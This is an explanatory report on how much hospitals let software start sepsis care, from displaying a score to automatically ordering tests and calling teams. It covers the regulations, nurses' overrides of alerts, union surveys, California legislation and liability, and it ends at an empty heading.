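A hospital can shorten the wait for a physician to call back by using *automated protocol initiation*, in which software places an order, creates a task or calls a team before a clinician has decided to do so. Naming a person for every task does not shorten that wait. A hospital can also limit software to showing a number, prompting an assessment or preparing orders for someone to sign.

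| Level | What the software does | Who decides | What can stop a mistake | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Display a score | Shows a number or colour | Whoever reads it | The reader's own check of the patient | No limit, because nothing starts |
| 2. Prompt an assessment | Asks someone to examine the patient | The person who examines | The examination | Until someone writes an order |
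| 3. Open an order set | Lists the orders, often already ticked | The clinician who signs | Reading the list before signing | Often seconds |
| 4. Prompt a standing order | Tells the nurse that the patient may meet the criteria | The nurse | The nurse's assessment, then a cancellation by the provider | Until the nurse carries out the order |
| 5. Place an order | Enters the order in the record | Nobody beforehand | A cancellation, or a question from the person who must carry it out | Minutes, for an urgent test |
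| 6. Call a team | Messages the team directly | Nobody beforehand; the team decides on treatment | The team's assessment | Until the team starts treatment |

A higher level of automation is not always more dangerous. A team that software calls to a false alarm can leave, whereas a doctor who signs a pre-ticked order set without reading it may give two litres of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

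### Displays, prompts and order sets

A surgical intensive care unit described in *Sooner is better* (2018) added a sepsis screening score to its bedside displays. Displaying the score does not start any clinical task, so it can help or harm a patient only if someone reads and trusts it.

OhioHealth's workflow for its Mansfield and Shelby hospitals uses prompts in the emergency department, but a nurse decides whether to start the sepsis protocol. If the nurse charts "Initiate Sepsis Protocol", the system pages the charge nurse, who tells the physician to see the patient within 10 minutes.

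The same document shows how an error could enter an automated rule. It sets the alert's white-cell limits at 12,000 or above and 400 or below. The usual lower limit is 4,000, so 400 is probably a typing mistake. A nurse would probably notice it, but software built to that specification would not flag most patients with a dangerously low count.

*How a Sepsis Protocol Is Changing Care Delivery for ED Nurses* (Hatfield, 2025) describes a sepsis protocol at Our Lady of the Lake, a health system in Louisiana. Before the protocol can start, the emergency nurse must record whether the patient's mental state has changed and whether she suspects infection. The software then combines her answers with other clinical data. The hospital wanted to avoid unnecessary blood cultures, which take a nurse considerable time to draw without contamination. It reports a 39% fall in sepsis mortality, but it also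 introduced a rapid blood test for sepsis, so the nurse's questions may not explain the fall.

At the third level, the software prepares the orders and a clinician signs them. Markowski (2016), an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins' Suburban Hospital, described an alert that appeared when a patient's lactate was above 2 and nobody had ordered a repeat test. The user could add the test with one click. He noted that the alert failed only if the user did not click.

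Nurses can also place order sets, if the hospital has authorised them to. The University of Utah's *Process Map* (2015) divides the work as follows:

1. The record system pages the charge nurse when a patient's early-warning score reaches 5.
2. The charge nurse calls the provider and tells the bedside nurse to order lactates.
3. The bedside nurse places a nursing order set: two lactate tests four hours apart, two blood cultures, and vital signs every two hours for three rounds, with a catheter urine sample if needed.
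4. The provider arrives within 15 minutes and, if infection is suspected, opens a separate physician order set.
5. If the first lactate is below 2, staff cancel the second.

The nursing set contains no antibiotics or fluids. The provider can stop anything more serious than a blood draw, but after 15 minutes the nurse may already have drawn the first samples. The map also includes a 24-hour lockout, which requires a reason. That is a long time to suppress the protocol for a patient who may develop an infection overnight.

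*Nursing* (2018), a Michigan order form for patients who screen positive for sepsis, makes a similar distinction. It covers two intravenous lines, two blood cultures, and lactate tests immediately and six hours later. For fluids, the nurse must notify the provider at once and "address IV fluid needs".

### Standing orders that a nurse can start

A standing order lets a nurse begin defined care without first asking a physician. The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2023) applies this to patients on its acute wards, outside intensive care:

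1. The software's sepsis score reaches a set level.
2. The nurse reviews the patient's risk factors and signs of deterioration.
3. If the patient meets the criteria and has had no lactate test in the previous six hours, an alert prompts the nurse to order one.
4. The nurse messages the responsible provider to report the order.
5. A provider who does not want the test enters a cancellation.

Toledo's nurses order the test if a patient has a known or suspected infection and at least two signs of deterioration. They order it if the model's score is high, even if they see no infection. They can also order it because they are worried. A nurse who is highly confident that the patient does not have sepsis can record her reason and pause the alerts.

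The policy sets no waiting period between the nurse's message and the blood draw. A provider who reads the message ten minutes late may find that the nurse has already taken the sample. For a lactate test, that seems an acceptable tradeoff for speed.

An unsigned revision from June 2026 extends the order to the emergency department and removes the three documented choices. The nurse still does a screening assessment, but the draft no longer includes instructions for recording that a patient does not have sepsis. A hospital that makes this change should check that nurses can still select that answer on the alert screen.

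The University of Minnesota Medical Center tried a similar arrangement with a much simpler screen. *Electronically Triggered Sepsis Alert in Non-Intensive Care Inpatients* (2019) covers 10,335 patients admitted between August 2015 and March 2016. Two abnormal signs from a modified version of SIRS, or three in the first 24 hours after an operation, prompted the nurse to draw blood for an immediate lactate test. Physicians heard about the result only if it was above 2.

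The alert fired for about a third of all patients. After surgery, only 13% of the lactates were above 2, compared with 25% among the other patients, so nurses drew roughly seven normal samples from surgical patients for every raised one, even with the stricter rule. The patients who set off the alert after surgery had more wound infections (7%, compared with 2%) and stayed in hospital about five days longer. The alert therefore identified patients with a harder recovery, but a lactate test was apparently not the best way to find out what was wrong with them.

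### What Medicare and state law require

Medicare's conditions of participation are the standards that a US hospital must meet to receive Medicare payment. The rule on medical records, section 482.24 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows standing orders, order sets and protocols, on paper or in software, under four conditions:

- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders review and approve them.
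- They are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same leaders regularly review whether they are still useful and safe.
- A practitioner responsible for the patient promptly signs, dates and times each order in the record.

Medicare's guidance to hospital inspectors also requires the protocol to give specific criteria for starting the order. It bars hospitals from using a standing order to require staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice.

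Each state defines that scope in its nursing practice law, which its board of nursing interprets. Registered nurses can generally assess patients and carry out orders, but they cannot make a medical diagnosis or choose a prescription drug without an advanced licence. Those rules easily allow an instruction to draw blood for a lactate test when the temperature and pulse pass stated limits, but not one to choose a suitable antibiotic for anyone who seems to have sepsis. The federal rule does not exclude drugs from standing orders, but the right antibiotic depends on where the infection is, and deciding that usually means making a diagnosis.

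Toledo's 2023 policy names the chief executive, the chief of staff and the chief nursing officer, but no pharmacy leader. The hospital may have recorded the pharmacy's approval elsewhere. Any hospital copying a policy like this needs pharmacy approval, even though lactate is a blood test, because the federal rule covers every standing order. Its lawyers should also compare the criteria with its state's nursing law.

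Another problem with automatic orders is that the record still needs a responsible practitioner's signature. If the software enters an order under the name of a physician who has not seen the alert, that physician becomes responsible for a test without being told about it. A notification sent with the order, like the Toledo nurse's message, deals with this.

### Orders that software places by itself

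Banner's hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, let its software order lactate tests based on patients' vital signs and laboratory results. *Clinical Performance of an Interactive Clinical Decision Support System* (Raschke, Khurana and colleagues, 2017) covers all 8,867 adults admitted in the first quarter of 2014. When a patient had both SIRS signs and organ dysfunction within eight hours, the software alerted the nurse and the physician. If nobody had ordered a lactate test, it entered an urgent order and gave the clinician the option to cancel it.

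| What happened at the first trigger | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The software was never triggered | 7,467 | 0.8% |
| A clinician cancelled the automatic order | 337 | 2.7% |
| Lactate below 2.2 | 721 | 7.9% |
| Lactate 2.2 to 3.9 | 247 | 13.0% |
| Lactate about 4.0 or higher | 95 | 42.1% |

The last three rows include 479 patients whose clinicians had already ordered the test. The software ordered it for the other 921, and clinicians cancelled 37% of those orders. The patients whose tests were cancelled died about as often as the average patient in the hospital (2.2%), so the clinicians seem to have chosen well. The cancel button therefore worked as a safeguard, at least in a hospital where staff used it often.

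Of the 584 automatic tests that went ahead, 129 found a raised lactate. Raschke and colleagues reviewed the charts of 61 such patients and found that 33 were having a life-threatening event. Eighteen had sepsis, and most of the others had bleeding, respiratory failure or another emergency. Another 18 of the 61 showed no sign of deterioration. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tests improved treatment. Some clinicians might have ordered a lactate an hour later anyway.

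OhioHealth uses a narrower trigger. When a clinician orders a patient's first blood culture in 48 hours, the software adds an order for lactate. The clinician already suspects infection, so the software doesn't have to predict it. However, the software does nothing for a patient whose infection nobody has noticed.

OhioHealth's software also automatically orders the repeat lactate test for SEP-1. One line of the workflow sets the repeat at three hours, and another sets it at four. Either could meet the six-hour limit, but staff and programmers need to work from the same one.

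Other hospitals have automated the repeat test in different ways:

- HMH Maestro's *Epic Update Sepsis Order Protocol* (2019) tells providers at three New Jersey hospitals to use the sepsis order set, which places a second lactate automatically after three hours if the first is above 2. They are not to order lactate separately.
- Marshfield Labs' *Laboratory News* (2021) describes a Wisconsin system that orders both tests at the start and discontinues the second if the first is normal.
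- Dartmouth Health asks the provider whether to repeat an abnormal test, with "Yes" as the default answer.
- BJH Lab, a hospital laboratory in St Louis, adds another test three hours later if the second result is also above 2.0.

Marshfield's design is safer if the software fails, because the patient has an unnecessary blood draw when the rule that should cancel the second test does not run. If a rule had to add the test instead, a failure would mean the patient misses it, and staff might not notice because they would expect the software to handle it.

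*Lab Alert—Reflex Lactic Acid Order* describes a case of this second kind of failure. When a laboratory cancelled and reordered a lactate test, its Cerner record system did not recognise the new order and never generated the repeat. To fix this, the laboratory told staff to reorder with the same code. A daily list of patients with a raised first lactate and no second order would catch such failures whatever their cause.

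A repeat lactate test is nevertheless the best candidate for a fully automatic order. A measured lactate above 2.0 triggers it, so it avoids the false alarms of a risk score. Someone has already decided to investigate, and all that remains is remembering when the repeat is due.

### Calling a response team automatically

In August 2016, Samsung Medical Center in Seoul began using software to alert its medical emergency team, a group of intensive care physicians who treat deteriorating patients on the wards. Previously, ward staff had to phone the team. After the change, the software also texted the team whenever a nurse charted vital signs that produced an early-warning score of 7 or more, unless the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) compared the 41 months before the change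 with the 41 months after it.

| Patients seen with a score of 7 or more | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 639 | 957 |
| Median time from first warning sign to the call | 60 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Visits in which the team only gave advice | 85 | 357 |
| Deaths in hospital, excluding patients who limited treatment | 218 (38.5%) | 231 (27.2%) |

The call came 26 minutes sooner, a substantial gain. But most of the growth in the team's work came from visits that ended in advice alone, which rose by 272, while all other visits rose by 46.

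The fall in the death rate is harder to interpret. The number of deaths did not fall, and the rate dropped because the team saw more patients. The team may have reached patients early enough to save them, or seen more patients who would have survived anyway. Na and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found 27% lower odds of death, but a study that counts only the patients a team visits cannot fully separate these explanations.

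Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, avoided this problem by counting everyone admitted to two ward areas of a British hospital. After monitors began relaying abnormal vital signs to the response team, notifications rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

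The largest recent study, from New Jersey, covers deterioration in general, not sepsis alone. Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts serious decline from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age (published in NEJM AI; summarised in RWJBarnabas Health, 2026).

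The index runs from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. When it reaches the red band, at about 60, the software messages the rapid-response team's phones. The hospitals bypassed the bedside nurse and the patient's physician to avoid adding to their workload and delaying care, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review). The software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid-response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

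After the introduction, the response team attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which suggests that the extra calls did not lead to many unnecessary transfers.

The automatic calls probably did not produce this whole difference. For every 100 high-risk stays, the team attended about 12 more and there were 4.5 fewer deaths. If the extra visits alone explained the fall in deaths, more than one in three of those visits would have saved a life. Earlier visits may have helped some patients whom the team would have seen anyway. But the hospitals also trained staff and added alerts within the record, and the researchers credit the combination. The health system was still moving hospitals to Epic's record system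 while it introduced the index, and changes in charting could have altered which patients counted as high-risk.

A call to a team has an advantage over an automatic treatment order because it brings a skilled person to the patient and leaves the choice of treatment open. However, it takes up that person's time. A newer deterioration system at Duke University Hospital sends the response team's charge nurse 8.7 notifications a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. If each took 20 minutes, they would occupy almost three hours a day.

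### The case for letting software start more

When software starts a task, the task does not depend on a nurse's willingness to wake a physician or on anyone remembering it at shift change. Nurses in Shields's study did not always pass alerts on, and nurses at Duke could not always reach a busy physician. In either case, an automatic order would still have reached the record. It would also have done so at 3 a.m. on an understaffed ward, where patients depend most on who happens to notice them.

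The 129 raised lactate results at Banner are the strongest evidence for automatic tests. The software ordered these tests when no clinician had, and more than half of the patients whose charts Raschke and colleagues reviewed were in immediate danger. If the software had waited for a clinician to order the test, these patients might have been found later.

Standing orders can also help hospitals complete the bundle. Adventist Health Glendale in California raised its SEP-1 compliance from 54% to 90% with a nurse-led protocol and KATE, a system that helps triage nurses recognise sepsis. The American Hospital Association's *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* presents the result as a case study from KATE's vendor, so it is weak evidence about the software. Still, one would expect this kind of improvement when nurses no longer have to wait for routine orders.

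How much time automation saves depends on which step was delaying the patient's care. The 71-year-old surgical patient in the opening example had her blood drawn at 15:00, after the physician signed the orders. With a standing order, the nurse could have drawn it at 14:35, and the lactate of 2.6 would have come back at about 15:00 instead of 15:25. But the antibiotic would probably still have arrived at 15:35, because the delay was at the pharmacy. To give it sooner, the hospital would have to speed up the physician's visit or the pharmacy's work.

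### Ranking tasks by harm and reversibility

Automation is easiest to justify when a mistake has minor consequences and staff can undo it. The four main parts of the bundle differ greatly in both respects.

| Task | Harm to a patient without sepsis | Can staff undo it? | Highest sensible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | A needle stick, lost time and a result that may mislead | Yes, until the draw | Automatic order, with an easy way to cancel |
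| Blood cultures | More blood taken, and a false positive if skin bacteria enter the sample | Yes, until the draw | Standing order after a nurse's assessment |
| First antibiotic dose | Allergic reaction, side effects, disturbed gut bacteria, resistance | No, though they can stop the next dose | Order set that a provider signs |
| Fluid, 30 mL/kg | Fluid in the lungs, especially with heart or kidney failure | Partly: they can stop the infusion, but removing fluid may take drugs or dialysis | Order set that a provider signs after examining the patient |

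The last column is a judgement, and a hospital could reasonably choose differently. A children's hospital might want a person to approve every needle stick. An emergency department with a physician at hand might let the software order cultures automatically.

Even a lactate test can lead to harm. Seizures, liver disease and some drugs can raise lactate without sepsis. If the hospital's protocol calls for fluid at every result of 4.0 or more, and a clinician signs the order in a hurry, an automatic test comes close to giving fluid automatically. A normal result can also mislead. At Banner, patients who triggered the software but had a normal lactate were still ten times as likely to die as those who never triggered it.

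Delaying blood cultures also carries a risk. Antibiotics can stop bacteria from growing in the sample, so a nurse who gives them first may lose the chance to identify the infection. This is a good reason to let nurses who suspect infection draw cultures before the physician arrives.

None of these hospitals' protocols lets software start antibiotics or fluids without a human decision. The software orders blood tests and calls people, and a provider orders the treatment. The limit is similar in Utah's map, the Michigan form and OhioHealth's workflow, although different organisations wrote them. A system elsewhere may go further.

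There are good medical reasons for this limit. A score does not identify the source of an infection, which determines the choice of antibiotic. It also may not reflect a reason to withhold fluid that is obvious at the bedside. In Nevada, for example, a nurse refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient whom an alert had flagged. Automatically giving antibiotics after every alert would also contradict Prescott and colleagues' guideline.

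### What ten alerts a day would start

Suppose that a hospital has ten sepsis alerts a day and a PPV of 20%, so that two patients have sepsis and eight do not. Over a year, that comes to 730 patients with sepsis and 2,920 without. If every alert started the task, staff would carry out the following:

| Task | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| One lactate test | 730 draws | 2,920 draws |
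| Two sets of blood cultures | 1,460 sets | 5,840 sets |
| One antibiotic dose | 730 doses | 2,920 doses |
| 30 mL/kg of fluid, at 70 kg (2.1 litres) | 1,533 litres | 6,132 litres |

At ten minutes each, the unnecessary lactate draws would take nearly 490 hours of staff time. A hospital might accept this extra work to find severe illness sooner, and some of the tests would reveal other emergencies. If clinicians cancelled 37% of the orders, as they did at Banner, they would prevent about 1,340 draws a year.

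If skin bacteria contaminated 3% of the culture sets, a commonly used upper limit for good practice, about 175 sets from patients without sepsis would give false positive results. Some of those patients would then receive antibiotics they did not need.

The fluid would be much more dangerous. If one in ten of the patients without sepsis had serious heart or kidney failure, about 290 patients a year would receive two litres of fluid that their bodies could not easily clear.

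Many patients with sepsis would not need that fluid either, because they have neither low blood pressure nor a very high lactate. At Banner, only 95 of the 1,063 patients with a lactate result (9%) were in the highest lactate group. A 20% PPV for sepsis therefore overstates how often an alert would correctly start a fluid bolus.

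## What the nurse does when the protocol does not fit the patient

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to follow a sepsis protocol that called for intravenous fluids. He told Scientific American that he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start the fluids.

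When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. This tube connects a patient with failing kidneys to a machine that cleans the blood. Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

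This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but called AI a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), an earlier Associated Press article, reports that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluid and does not mention dopamine. In both versions, the woman did not get the large, fast dose in the protocol. Neither reports whether she had sepsis or how she fared afterwards.

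Nobody has documented what kind of software raised the flag. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists both the developer and the technology as unknown, so it could have been a machine-learning score or a simple rule based on vital signs. The database dates the incident to February 2026 only because Scientific American published its article then.

In both accounts, the software only flagged possible sepsis. The hospital's protocol linked the flag to fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to give them, then told him again after he objected. A more accurate score might not have prevented the argument, because the flag may have been right. The woman's blood pressure was very low, and a dialysis catheter is a common route for bacteria into the blood. Hart needed a quick way to get a physician's decision, and he got that decision only because a physician happened to be within earshot.

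### What the fluid can do

In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak. SEP-1 calls for about two litres of intravenous fluid, which helps restore blood flow to the organs. Healthy kidneys remove the surplus as urine, but a dialysis patient may pass almost no urine, so the surplus stays in the body until the next dialysis session. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump the extra volume, so pressure rises in the blood vessels of the lungs and fluid seeps into the air spaces. The patient becomes breathless and may need a ventilator.

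But withholding fluid can also kill, because low blood pressure deprives the organs of oxygen. Kuttab, Lykins and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation and Predictors of Fluid Resuscitation in Patients With Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, studied 1,032 emergency patients. Those who did not receive 30 mL/kg within three hours had 52% higher odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 3% to 124%), and the association held regardless of other diseases such as heart or kidney failure.

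In *Association Between Volume of Fluid Resuscitation and Intubation in High-Risk Patients With Sepsis, Heart Failure, End-Stage Renal Disease, and Cirrhosis* (2020), Khan and colleagues looked for the harm that Hart feared. Among about 200 of these high-risk patients, those who received the full volume of fluid were not significantly more likely to need a breathing tube than those who received less.

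Neither study randomly assigned patients to a fluid volume. Doctors probably gave less fluid to patients who already looked overloaded, which could hide the harm a full dose would have caused them. The results are a reason not to routinely withhold fluid from dialysis patients, but they do not show that a nurse can safely give a dialysis patient two litres without a physician's examination.

Under Medicare's specifications for SEP-1, a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can order less than 30 mL/kg of fluid if the record gives the volume and a reason, such as heart failure, kidney failure or concern about fluid overload. For a patient with a body mass index above 30, the clinician can base the dose on ideal rather than actual weight. A charge nurse who insists on the full dose in these cases to protect the hospital's SEP-1 result misunderstands the measure.

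The exception depends on what the provider documents, so a case can still fail if a bedside nurse withholds the fluid and records her own reason. Fluid volume was the most common failure Rhee and colleagues counted, and some of those patients may have received a sensible smaller dose that nobody explained in the chart.

### Following wrong advice and dismissing right advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's advice over other evidence, including one's own observations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured it in a randomised experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each.

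Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

Suchi Saria, the Johns Hopkins computer scientist whose group developed TREWS, argued in Scientific American that AI tools need to identify the signals behind an alert. An explanation can help a nurse check the alert. But Jabbour and colleagues also showed some participants which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, and the biased advice still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. A hospital should not rely on explanations alone to protect patients from wrong advice.

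In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge how urgently ten past patients needed emergency care. Participants did more than 50% better with the software than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and roughly 100% worse when they were most misleading. Nearly all were students, who may rely on software more than experienced nurses do. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan hospital, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

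Participants in both experiments worked from written cases, with no patient to examine and no supervisor telling them what to do. At St. Rose, the nurse had seen the catheter, and the pressure to comply came from a colleague. Hart already distrusted software, so training nurses to distrust it would not have helped Hart.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct alert. If 20% of alerts are correct, a nurse who dismisses every one without looking will be right four times out of five, so her experience gives her little reason to stop. In the earlier example of ten alerts a day, she and her colleagues would dismiss alerts for 730 patients with sepsis a year. At Banner, clinicians cancelled the automatic lactate test for 337 patients, about nine of whom died in hospital. Nobody knows whether the test would have helped any of them.

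A missing alert can also be misleading. In the union magazine article *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, said she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis alert ever firing. Override policies should therefore also let nurses start the sepsis response when the software has not raised an alert.

### The rule at UC Davis

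Beebe also described an alert she followed against her judgement. The software flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she was sure it had not taken account of his leukaemia. According to Becker's summary of a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol when the software flagged a patient. She would have needed a physician's approval to override it, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew blood for the test, although this exposed the patient to a risk of infection and extra cost, and the result was negative for sepsis.

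UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the *Journal* that protocols such as drawing blood after an alert were recommended but not required. It said a nurse who felt strongly that a protocol made no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician. The hospital said it would not discipline her for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care".

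Both accounts could be sincere. A policy may permit overrides while staff believe it forbids them, perhaps because a supervisor once said so or because the screen has no override option. A hospital can check by asking ten nurses on different shifts what they would do if the protocol did not fit a patient, then comparing their answers with the written policy.

Beebe's compliance was also less dangerous than Hart's would have been, because one needless blood draw does little harm, even to a patient with leukaemia, while two litres of fluid could have put the woman in Nevada on a ventilator. It makes sense to ask a nurse for a stronger reason to skip a blood test than to delay fluid until a physician arrives.

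### What the nurses' union found and wants

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has surveyed its members about AI twice. The first survey, which Becker's also describes, had 1,042 respondents. About a quarter (24%) said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. The union then reported what those nurses, about 250 people, could do about it:

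| Response | Share of the 250 | Share of all 1,042 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to override | 17% | 4% |
| Needed permission from a physician or supervisor | 34% | 8% |
| Not allowed to override | 31% | 7% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published figures. The 31% figure is alarming, but it does not mean that a third of nurses cannot override AI.

The second survey ran from 18 January to 4 March 2024 and had more than 2,300 respondents, according to National Nurses United. Sixty percent disagreed that they trusted their employer to introduce AI "with patient safety as the first priority". Among respondents whose facilities score patients' likely outcomes, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their judgement. Among those whose facilities use devices that record images and sounds to assess pain or wounds, 29% said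 they could not change the software's assessments. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* overstates the 40% finding by presenting it as a share of all respondents.

A nurse who cannot change a sepsis score may still be allowed to act differently from what it suggests. A hospital has good reason to stop staff from editing the calculated risk, because it needs the original number to judge the software later. But the nurse needs somewhere to record her disagreement, and permission to act on it. The 40% figure combines nurses who have both with nurses who have neither.

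The union surveyed its own members while it was campaigning on AI, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Neither survey covered sepsis alerts separately. The surveys are good evidence that some nurses feel unable to use their judgement, but they don't reliably show how many.

National Nurses United wants nurses to be able to override an algorithm using their own judgement without facing consequences at work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. It also wants regulators to test and approve all health-care AI before hospitals use it, and local unions to bargain over its introduction. In 2024 it called for an immediate pause on new AI in health care, but it does not rule out that AI could help nurses (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*).

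Hospitals reply that clinicians already have the final say. Kaiser Permanente told Healthcare Brew that its AI tools "don't make medical decisions" and do not replace human assessment. St. Rose and UC Davis gave similar answers. This may accurately describe policy at all three. But how much say a night-shift nurse has in practice depends on whether her charge nurse knows the policy, whether a physician answers the phone, and what happened to the last colleague who refused to follow a protocol.

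### Contract terms

Many of the union's contracts include terms on new technology. At UC Davis, the contract allowed Beebe, a union representative, to request formal talks with management before the hospital introduced a wearable monitor.

Hwang describes a more specific commitment won by nurses at Keck Medicine, a hospital system in Los Angeles. The hospital planned to introduce software that classifies how much care each patient needs. The nurses demanded to bargain and were preparing to picket when management promised in a memo to leave the final say on each patient's nursing hours to a registered nurse. The memo covers staffing, not treatment, and may be easier to withdraw than a contract clause. But it specifies the decision and who makes it, and a sepsis clause could do the same, for example by letting a registered nurse hold any task attached to an alert until a provider has examined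 the patient.

### California's new law and the bill that failed

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a bill about clinicians' judgement, and vetoed another. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a law firm summary. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgement when the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. Facilities may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence.

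The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The law's definition of a health care provider also includes registered nurses, so a nurse in Hart's position could cite the law. But it covers only AI systems, and a hospital might argue that a fixed rule based on pulse and temperature is not covered. The law also creates no complaint procedure for a nurse whose employer punishes her for an override. Licensing boards enforce it, mainly against physicians and unlicensed practice.

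The 18 June version of the vetoed bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her overriding or relying on a system's output. A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. She would still have had to meet the standard of care, so the bill would not have excused a careless override.

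National Nurses United argued that the bill would let nurses reject unsafe advice without fear and stop companies from scapegoating health workers. Hospitals and physicians' groups opposed it. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warned that staff could override potentially life-saving advice without review, and that hospitals could be sued for responding to an error with discipline or peer review. The first objection seems exaggerated if the June wording survived, because staff would still have a duty to meet the standard of care. The second is stronger, because an employer could say that it disciplined a nurse for a poor assessment, not for the override, and someone would have to decide whether the assessment was poor.

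Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it would have required the Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards outside that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). A panel of nurses and physicians could have made those rulings instead.

Other states have mostly legislated on different questions. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 bills in the first half of the year, of which 29 became law in 20 states. The main subjects were chatbots, insurers' and providers' use of AI, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. A Washington state law that took effect in June bars presenting AI as a nurse (The Stand, 2026). A U.S. Senate bill, the *Right to Override Act*, would protect clinicians nationwide who override AI.

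Older laws may help a nurse more than the new ones. Texas, for example, has long had a "safe harbor" procedure that lets a nurse ask for a review by other nurses if she believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient. Her employer may not retaliate against her for asking. The procedure applies whether the instruction came from software or from a supervisor.

### Who answers for harm

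If Hart had given the fluid and the woman had ended up on a ventilator, a US court would have asked whether each clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. It could have found several parties responsible.

| Party | Possible claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Gave a large dose of fluid despite seeing a dialysis catheter | Followed the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction |
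| Physician | Approved the fluid without examining her | Nobody mentioned the catheter |
| Hospital | Wrote a protocol with no exception for kidney failure; answers for its employees' mistakes | Staff were free to depart from the protocol |
| Vendor | Sold software that was inaccurate or lacked proper warnings | The software only flagged sepsis, and clinicians chose the treatment |

The hospital or its insurer usually pays negligence claims against an employed nurse, but a state board can still act against the nurse's licence. A supervisor's instruction is rarely a complete defence for a nurse who could see the danger. Refusing an instruction can also lead to a claim. Hart could have faced one if he had withheld the fluid without telling anyone and the woman had died of shock.

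Claims against vendors are the least settled, because courts have decided few cases about clinical software. California already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred the argument that a clinician's failure to override the software was a *superseding cause*, a later event that ends the earlier party's responsibility. Under the bill, a vendor could still have asked the jury to assign part of the blame to the nurse. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the superseding-cause argument remains available in California. According to Nonalgorithmic, his veto message does not discuss this part of the bill.

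Hospitals and vendors stress that nurses are free to override the software, but this freedom can later become a reason to blame them for not doing so. A prompt call to the physician and a clear note are the best protection for each party.

### An override procedure

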